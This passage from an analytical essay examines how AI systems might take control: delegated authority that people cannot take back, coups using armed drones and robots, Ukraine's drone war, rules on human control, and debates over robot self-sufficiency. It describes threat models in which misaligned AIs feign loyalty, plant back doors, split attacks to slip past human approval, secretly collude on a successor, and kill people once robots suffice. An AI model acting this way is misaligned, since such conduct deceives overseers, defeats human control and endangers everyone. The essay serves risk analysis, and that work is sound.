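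Slow adoption would give people time to build controls, but they could also grow dependent on AI in that time. The health ministry, for example, took five years and never did anything reckless. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how different the two futures are. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Those executives would keep the authority to say no but might rarely have grounds to use it.

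### When people can't take authority back

The law supports human control. An AI system is not a legal person, so any authority it appears to have belongs to the people or organisation using it. In common-law countries an employer can usually withdraw even a human agent's authority at any time, though it may owe compensation for breaking a contract. An AI couldn't sue to keep its position. But withdrawing authority doesn't cancel contracts already made, so the health ministry might still have to honour several years of orders.

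A regulator can also act against a company that uses AI, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. But Cruise was easy to stop because hardly anyone depended on it. People in San Francisco could take a bus, drive or call a taxi with a human driver. If driverless cars had carried most of the city's food and commuters for 20 years, suspending the permits would have been much harder, even if the law allowed it.

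An institution can maintain an alternative if it is willing to pay for it. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, about a decade after dropping the subject, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The academy still had people who could teach it. A ministry could similarly keep 40 trained buyers instead of 20 and run purchasing without the AI for two weeks every year. The exercise would also show how much it would cost to go back to working without the AI. The extra buyers and the exercise would look like waste in every year when nothing went wrong, so a finance minister would be tempted to cut them.

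Automatic halts and reversible actions don't fully replace such practice. They let people undo an order or pause a market for five minutes, but then the usual system starts again. A ministry that wanted to stop using it for good would still need somebody else to do the work.

People also have to know when to step in. If the AI writes the performance reports, chooses the sample for inspection and drafts the answers to auditors, its supervisors may not notice that anything is wrong. Auditors who use a different company's AI would be more likely to notice, unless both models miss the same problems. A badly chosen measure can hide problems even when the AI is honest, but a dishonest AI would make this much worse.

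Competition could stop people from acting even after they had noticed the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. A country that kept people in charge might also fall behind one that didn't. This argument seems too pessimistic about ordinary industries, since airlines have followed expensive safety rules for decades. It is more convincing where governments fear each other, because they can't rely on a regulator to restrain both sides.

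The obstacles so far could all arise with AI systems that do exactly what people ask. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano added one that requires systems with aims of their own. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI that didn't want to go back. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

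Like Karnofsky's population of copies, this depends on the AIs wanting largely the same thing and acting together. Otherwise, people could use some of them to replace others, and revoking their control would be difficult but possible. If the AIs did act together, a government whose orders they ignored would have to send the police or the army to the data centres, which would work only if enough of the people and machines it sent still obeyed.

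## Armed machines that humans build for their own forces

Governments already buy armed machines in large numbers and connect them to software. A misaligned AI that could give those machines orders would have an army without having to hide a factory or compete for parts, because governments would already have paid for the weapons and deployed them.

An AI trying to use armed machines that humans had already built would still need *command access*, meaning whatever makes a machine accept an instruction as genuine. That could be a password, a cryptographic key, a post in the chain of command or control of the software updates. The possibility of an AI gaining this access is the best argument for taking the robot-army picture seriously, and the argument applies equally to a human giving the orders.

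### Soldiers who refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building. The soldiers mostly held back, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had voted against the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave part of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

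In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and so must win and keep their loyalty, a dependence Kulveit and colleagues also describe. Engineers could instead train a military AI to obey one person, and every copy would obey that person too.

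Soldiers' refusal to obey has never been a reliable check on governments. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other units carried out the massacre. But a government whose officers refuse has to find others who will obey, and it may lose time or fail to find them, a risk that obedient machines would remove.

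An army needn't be fully automated for its machines to help a leader seize power. Forethought cites coups by very small forces: 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. Ten soldiers can't hold a country, though. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army stands aside out of sympathy, fear of bloodshed or confusion about who is winning. A leader with 10,000 loyal machines might still face 200,000 human soldiers who objected. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to help overcome this resistance too, for example by breaking into military communications and making the coup look as if it had already succeeded.

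Their argument is about future armies rather than those of 2026. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### Three ways to take command

A military's AI weapons could end up under the wrong command in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

| Who takes control | How | What might prevent it |
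|---|---|---|
| A leader with legal authority | Gives illegal orders to machines that obey that person | Approval by several people; machines that refuse illegal orders |
| A misaligned AI inside the command system | Gives orders itself, or steers officers who approve whatever it suggests | Officers with enough time and independent information |
| An outsider, human or AI | Breaks in, or uses a hidden back door | Secure software, varied designs, a separate off switch |

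A leader could stage a coup with obedient machines that work exactly as designed. The head of state is often commander-in-chief, which gives designers a respectable reason to make weapons follow that person's orders. If designers are rushed, perhaps by an approaching war, they may never decide what a machine should do when those orders are illegal. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law.

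Designers could try to build machines that refuse illegal orders. But a weapon that decides which orders to obey might also refuse a legitimate one, such as an order to stand down, and that ability would be very useful to a misaligned AI. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also suggest a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This would help, though anyone who stole access to the switch could disarm a country during a war.

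A misaligned AI could gain command without openly disobeying anyone, if officers came to rely on its advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an army without AI would be outmatched, so governments would find it dangerous to remove AI once they had adopted it. It warns that human oversight could shrink to someone clicking "accept, accept, accept". If one officer supervised 200 drones and each asked to fire once an hour, the officer would have an average of 18 seconds to decide on each request.

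Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system mistook them for missiles, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. These errors were accidental, but an AI that chose what to show the crew could cause similar ones deliberately.

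Hendrycks and colleagues would have people explicitly approve the most serious attacks rather than every small one. This seems sensible because it gives people more time for the decisions that matter most. But an AI might avoid this check by dividing a large attack into many small ones.

A human coup could also end with an AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong version of the Forethought paper, argues that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, the new ruler would already have removed most of the people who could stop it. Forethought likewise thinks such a coup might last only until the AI systems took power for themselves.

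An outsider would have to break into many weapons at once. Davidson and his co-authors give two reasons this might be possible, though it sounds implausible for armies that take security seriously. A small group, or an AI, might have far better hacking tools than anyone else. And if one company's AI had designed most of an army's systems, they might share flaws, so finding one could give an attacker access to all of them. The attacker might not have to find a flaw, because the AI that designed the weapons could have planted one.

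### Hacked humanoids

Hendrycks and colleagues also consider robots not built for fighting. In what they call a simple path to catastrophe, somebody releases an AI without safeguards, and it hacks humanoid robots in factories, warehouses and homes. It makes a mixture of biological weapons and has the robots spread them. Once people can no longer resist, it gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control.

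The robots in this scenario work as laboratory assistants and couriers, so they replace recruited people more than soldiers. Using them would solve some of an AI's problems with informers and unskilled helpers, but they would have to be far more capable than the robots on sale in 2026. The scenario also skips over obtaining biological materials and getting them to work, steps at which Aum Shinrikyo's trained members failed.

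Taking over the robots may be the easiest step. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in humanoid and four-legged robots from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, that let an attacker take full control of them via Bluetooth. An infected robot could infect others within range. Hendrycks and his co-authors present the scenario as a simplified baseline and write that other plans could be faster and "rely less on robotics".

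### Amodei's drone army

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats armed machines as a more central danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is concerned about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his description of a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". A powerful AI would control each drone locally, and an even more powerful one would coordinate them all across the world.

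Amodei's reasoning is similar to Forethought's. In Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he says that human soldiers work within a framework of discipline and ethics and can question an unlawful command, while drones would carry it out. A leader planning something monstrous with an army of ten million people has to worry about every one of the hundreds of thousands of officers it needs.

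According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he sees legitimate defensive uses for such weapons and doesn't conclude that democracies should give them up. His main worry is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Having more people at the button would make it harder for an ambitious president to misuse the drones. It would help less against an AI that misled all of those people, and not at all against an intruder who bypassed the button.

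### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Millions of drones already exist, but the central AI that commands them in the robot-army picture does not. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, usually straight into the target. A senior Ukrainian lawmaker told The New York Times in early 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides.

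Ground robots are much less common. Most carry supplies or bring back wounded soldiers, and some carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv attacked a Russian position using ground robots and drones but no infantry. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. He also said that unmanned machines had captured a Russian position without infantry. People operated the machines remotely.

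Very few of these machines are autonomous in the strict sense. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, less than 1% of all the drones it bought. With most of these systems, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Bondar found that the software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

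An improvement that large gives both sides a strong reason to automate more. In 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets on its own. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it would be hard for anyone to confirm or refute, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval and the wreckage may look identical either way.

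Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 suggests that small machines can do a lot of damage but need a lot of human help. Lorries carried the drones close to the bases, apparently without the drivers knowing what was inside. The drones hit about 20 aircraft, according to American officials. Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones and as many operators, after a year and a half of preparation. Software could take over the flying if a drone lost its signal, but human agents had spent months getting the drones within range of the bases.

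### Rules on human control

The United States doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, rewritten in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

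Suppliers can set stricter limits in their contracts, and Forethought recommends this partly because a government can't change such terms by itself. But a government can still punish a supplier that sets these limits and turn to another. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

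UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that operate without human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Most countries support some kind of agreement. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee passed a nonbinding resolution on the subject by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against it. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons in Geneva for years, but it works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

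The major powers have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement included no way to verify compliance and did not cover other weapons.

### What would get in the way

Many different systems control the world's armed machines. About 500 companies make drones in Ukraine alone, countries keep their command systems apart, and armies usually separate their own nuclear forces from the rest. This makes a global hijacking much harder than a national one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into any one of ten separate command systems. The chance of breaking into all ten is about 0.1% if the systems have nothing in common, but 50% if they all contain the same flaw.

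The real figure depends on what the systems share, and they may share more than their owners realise. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many countries rely on Chinese manufacturers for important drone and robot parts. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, but warns that this achieves little if those providers all use one company's AI for design work. Shared communications can also be a weakness. On 24 July 2025 a software failure at Starlink, the satellite internet service that much of the Ukrainian army uses, cut connections for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service was down along the entire front.

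Jamming stops a lot of drones. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. An AI that tried to direct a million drones by radio would have the same trouble. Autonomy makes a drone much harder to jam, but it would also make hijacking harder in mid-flight, since a drone that ignores the radio can't receive new orders from anybody. The attacker would have to change the software beforehand, when engineers still had a chance to find the change. (The drone's rightful owner couldn't call it back either.)

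Armed machines also depend on people to maintain and prepare them. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small attack drones need far fewer, but somebody still has to charge the battery, attach the explosive and carry the drone to a launch site. Most of these small drones can be used only once and fly for less than an hour, so a hijacked force would quickly run out of them if the crews refused to prepare more.

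In drone warfare, the people who can refuse are therefore those who load and launch the drones, rather than the person who fires. They are a weaker check, because a technician who charges batteries in a depot may not know what the drones will attack. They also can't stop a surprise attack by drones that are already armed and in position. Such an attack might be enough for a coup in a small capital, but to hold a large country for months, a ruler would have to keep the crews obedient or replace them with machines too.

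### A coup before a war

The film version gets one important thing right in having people arm Skynet because they trust it with their defence. The long war between humanity and machines that follows is much less likely. A successful seizure of automated forces would probably be over in hours and look like a coup. The AI would use the victims' own weapons, mostly small drones and vehicles rather than metal soldiers. Many people wouldn't know whether the orders came from the president, a hacker or the AI, and some officers would obey because the orders arrived through the usual system.

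Such a coup would also start in one country. An AI that gained command of Ghana's army, or even America's, would still face every other state's forces, including nuclear weapons it didn't control. It might prefer to leave a human ruler in place as a front, because foreign governments would be more likely to attack an AI than a human dictator.

An open war would be most likely if the seizure only partly succeeded. Some units would obey the new commander and others would resist, so both sides would have people as well as machines. The AI's side would also need mechanics, ammunition and fuel every day, so a plan that had relied on surprise would then depend on how long people kept supplying them.

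## Why an AI without people would need robots

An AI that took over through a coup, a cyber campaign or a pandemic would still run on machines that people maintain. Engineers balance the electricity grid, drivers deliver fuel, and technicians replace failed parts in data centres. If those people died or stopped work, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and data centres often have only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators.

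Chips would last longer. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault ruined a chip, about 9% would fail in a year, and half would be gone after seven or eight years. Actual losses would be slower, because restarting fixes many faults. An AI with its own solar panels and a store of spare chips might therefore survive for years without people, but it would be using up equipment it couldn't replace.

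In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as AI systems with enough machinery to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would need robots to maintain power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. At first they could also grow by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out.

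An AI would need more than intelligence to survive without people. It might know how to run a power station while people still did all the physical work there, and if everyone died at that point, it might not be able to build robots before the power failed. Cotra expects any such dependence on people to be short-lived. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

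An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, which is why RAND's team listed the ability to keep going without people as a requirement for extinction. That gives an AI that wants to survive a strong reason to wait, but it wouldn't stop one that doesn't care about surviving or that overestimates what its robots can do. And Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

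### Ten years or fifty

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has long reported on robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs and human helpers cost too much for a business with thin margins. He makes a similar point about Waymo's driverless cars. Their software handled 99% of situations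 correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Cotra's shorter forecast depends on AI research being automated first. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three thresholds for any part of the economy. Machines reach *adequacy* when they could produce anything at all without people. They reach *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Cotra says no major sector has reached even the first threshold. If everybody stopped farming, for example, tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero.

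She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, the main remaining work would be to install AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

"Mainly" covers a great deal of work, and Lee's examples are about this kind of work. The delivery robots spread slowly even though the technology was ready. But they are an imperfect guide to how fast a robot that could do most manual jobs would spread, because that robot would attract far more money.

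### Hands and breakdowns

Companies already make humanoid robots, but few of these robots do useful work. Cotra thinks their software is more to blame than their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult because it takes just the right force.

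Denain and Rivière provide some support for both. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. If enough manufacturers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot might triple or more, and reducers are already the scarcest component. But better software has often made up for simple hardware, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

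In published tests, AI models that control robots typically succeed around 80–90% of the time under controlled conditions. In April 2026, Generalist reported that its *GEN-1* model averaged 99% on tasks where the company's previous model had managed 64%. Generalist had trained the base model on half a million hours of human activity recorded by wearable devices, and each task then took only about an hour of robot data. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose to show, and it says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Still, the improvement came largely from more data and better software, as Cotra would expect.

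Robots look less capable in academic benchmarks. *RoboLab* (2026) tested general-purpose robot models in simulation and found low success rates, especially on longer tasks. The models often partly understood a task and then failed near the end. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on real robots, with chores such as folding a towel or putting a bowl on a coaster. One of them, ACT, succeeded in 18% of attempts at familiar tasks and 8% at unfamiliar ones. ACT is a fairly old method, so its scores are better read as a baseline than as the limit of what robots can do.

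Long jobs require much higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a repair has 100 steps and a robot does each correctly 99% of the time, it will finish the whole job without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Robots can correct some of their mistakes. A GEN-1 robot that had a poor grip on a washer could put it down and pick it up again. But a robot that damaged a transformer might not get a second try, and it couldn't practise on 1,800 transformers beforehand.

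Lee is just as worried about wear. If an elbow motor gives out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will want to buy it. An AI without people wouldn't need to make a profit, but its robots would have to spend time on repairs. If each robot works for 150 hours before it breaks, and repairing it and making the new parts takes 15 hours of robot labour, a tenth of the robots' working time goes on repairs. If it takes 150 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair each other. Wear would also limit how many robots get built in the first place, because manufacturers won't make millions that nobody buys.

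### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep one particular machine working, and much of this isn't in any textbook. (The robots in Čapek's play had the same trouble.)

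Cotra answers that chip factories can't keep up with demand from AI companies, so it is profitable to train AI to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs long before anyone disappears. She also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that factories would gain much from more automation, because he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there to handle problems.

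The first answer is convincing for chipmaking, but AI also depends on thousands of less profitable products, from pump seals to cleaning chemicals. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies would have less reason to train AI for each of these. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably learn many such jobs together, as language models learned coding and essay writing from the same broad training. The trial-and-error answer depends on how much time the AI has. An AI with several years' worth of spare chips could keep running while its first attempts at making new ones failed, but it would also need a power supply that lasted as long.

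### How many people would be enough

An AI doesn't have to replace everyone at once. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them exactly what to do. He agreed that this could work a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, although he hoped people wouldn't accept it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take to keep the AIs running. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of humans. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he wasn't sure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that the jobs robots can't finish are spread all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect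 cables.

Cotra's guess is that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 30 million, and the amount of AI stays the same, automation would reduce it as follows:

| Share of the work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects robots to take over 95–99% of a typical job, with a person hired for the rest. That would still require between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. To reduce that to Cotra's figure of thousands, robots would have to do almost all the awkward remaining tasks, and Waymo's experience suggests that these take the longest to automate.

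The number of people AIs need matters because a few thousand are much easier to control than a few million. Cotra says that once AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group, coerced or willing, could keep them running. Millions of workers could stop an AI by going on strike, but only if they knew it had taken over. If their jobs and wages stayed the same, most power-station staff would probably keep going to work. An AI that depended on people would therefore have a reason not to exterminate them, but it might still be able to rule them.

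Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Lee would change his mind if humanoids became cheap, durable and common, since specialised robots usually leave something for a person to do. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole process of producing AI and track how many people it needs.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

Few robots exist now, but robots that build robots could multiply. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine how quickly in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They describe three stages:

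| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow an AI's instructions | A single increase of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that make robots and factories | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build almost anything | Doubling in days or weeks |

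The first stage needs no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI instructions could make workers twice as productive, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplied together, these give a twelvefold increase, which they round to about tenfold. The tripling seems generous because it comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of the best firms have advantages, such as a good location or a famous product, that an AI couldn't give to every firm.

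They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing in 2022, when each dollar of buildings and equipment produced about 48 cents of value, so factories that made only more factories might double in about two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. The cost of rapid factory construction lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about a year.

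Both estimates assume that robots can already do all the physical work, which Lee doubts. The manufacturing figure also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories rely on, and those would have to double too. Forethought gives two different times for the first doubling, on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

That difference matters a lot because growth is expected to speed up. Robots become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The total stays under six years, even for the roughly 30 doublings from 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, which is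 about the number they think the Earth's sunlight could support. If the first doubling takes three years, the total is about 18 years.

Shortages of copper or land would slow production long before there were 100 trillion robots, so the end of that calculation shouldn't be taken literally. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of slow-improving equipment could hold everything back. They base the final speeds on animals, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but it is little evidence of when engineers, or AIs, could match it.

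### Robots first, killing later

Some accounts of AI catastrophe need no robot economy because they assume a superintelligence would invent tiny self-replicating machines. These could multiply in secret, kill everyone at once and then provide the AI with power and computing. Many people doubt that either the machines or the superintelligence is possible, so they dismiss the danger of AI catastrophe altogether.

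*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes control of one country, probably through human front men. The AI builds an economy there that can run without people, then attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. The robots running this economy would probably include humanoids, "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery", because existing machinery is built for human bodies.

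The essay is more convincing about an AI's need for a robot economy than about the middle step, in which the AI builds one. It suggests that this step might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world's. It would also have to stay hidden, perhaps underground, because other countries could bomb it before it was finished. Even Forethought's faster estimates wouldn't take one country from a small number of robots to an economy of that size in a year. The essay also notes that an AI could rule the world without robots if it kept people alive to work for it.

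AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, avoids the problem of secrecy by having people build the robots willingly. In the version where the United States and China keep racing, events happen in this order:

| Date in the story | Robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Too few to matter | Could probably still switch the AI off, so it avoids an open coup |
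| 2028 | Output reaches a million a month | Build factories while the AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses |
| 2029 | Factories spread to new zones around the world | Most live on a generous basic income and have no real work |
| Mid-2030 | Robots run the economy | Almost everyone dies from engineered pathogens, and drones kill the survivors |

Each government thinks it needs the robots to keep up with the other. Their AIs then secretly agree on a joint successor that serves neither country. The successor waits unusually long to betray people because its position keeps improving, and it eventually kills them mainly because they are in the way of its factories.

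The dates in AI 2027 look too early. Its million robots a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, two years later. The comparison is a little unfair because AI 2027 includes other kinds of robot and has a superintelligence managing the factories, whereas Denain and Rivière assume human managers. AI 2027 also largely follows Forethought's estimate of how fast a robot economy would double, so those two estimates are not independent.

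The order of events is more believable than the dates, because an AI that killed its workers before it had robots would soon stop running. Waiting also might not look suspicious, because in the story people see robots making them richer for more than a year and trust the AI more with every month that passes without a betrayal.

### Robots in place of recruits

Robots could also help an AI long before it was self-sufficient. A capable robot could gather the parts for a weapon, assemble it and deliver it, so the AI wouldn't have to recruit people who might refuse or report the plan. Some robotics researchers therefore argue that AI safety has neglected *physical AI*, AI that acts directly on the world through a machine such as a robot or drone. They accept that current AI systems could more easily get help from a person than from a robot. That may change, because investors have put almost $19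 billion into companies developing general-purpose robots and the models that control them.

These researchers also doubt that safeguards designed for chatbots will work in robots. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude used a robot's camera to photograph confidential material and gave the picture to a user, although it would have refused to reveal the same secrets in text. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, since a drone that switches off in flight will fall. And if thousands of robots run the same model, an unusual situation could make them all fail in the same way.

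Companies will have to fix most ordinary failures, because few people want a home robot that gets one job in ten wrong. The harder problem is a robot that behaves well in every test and then causes harm in a situation nobody tested. One robot could injure a few people, which is serious but local. The risk becomes catastrophic only if large numbers of robots act together, or if they do the physical work an AI needs for something worse.

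Most of the robot-army picture would still be wrong. The AI would need robots, but most of them would work as mechanics, miners and couriers. It wouldn't need malice, and the robots could spread for years without open conflict. People would see this happening and would probably welcome the robots. Governments that tracked the number of armed robots would also be measuring the wrong thing, because unarmed robots in chip factories and power stations could do more to make people dispensable than a much larger number of armed ones.

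The distinction between robot workers and robot soldiers wouldn't stay clear, however. In AI 2027, the same industrial zones make factory robots and military drones, and an AI that controlled those zones could change what they produced. Robots could also replace drone crews who might refuse to help.
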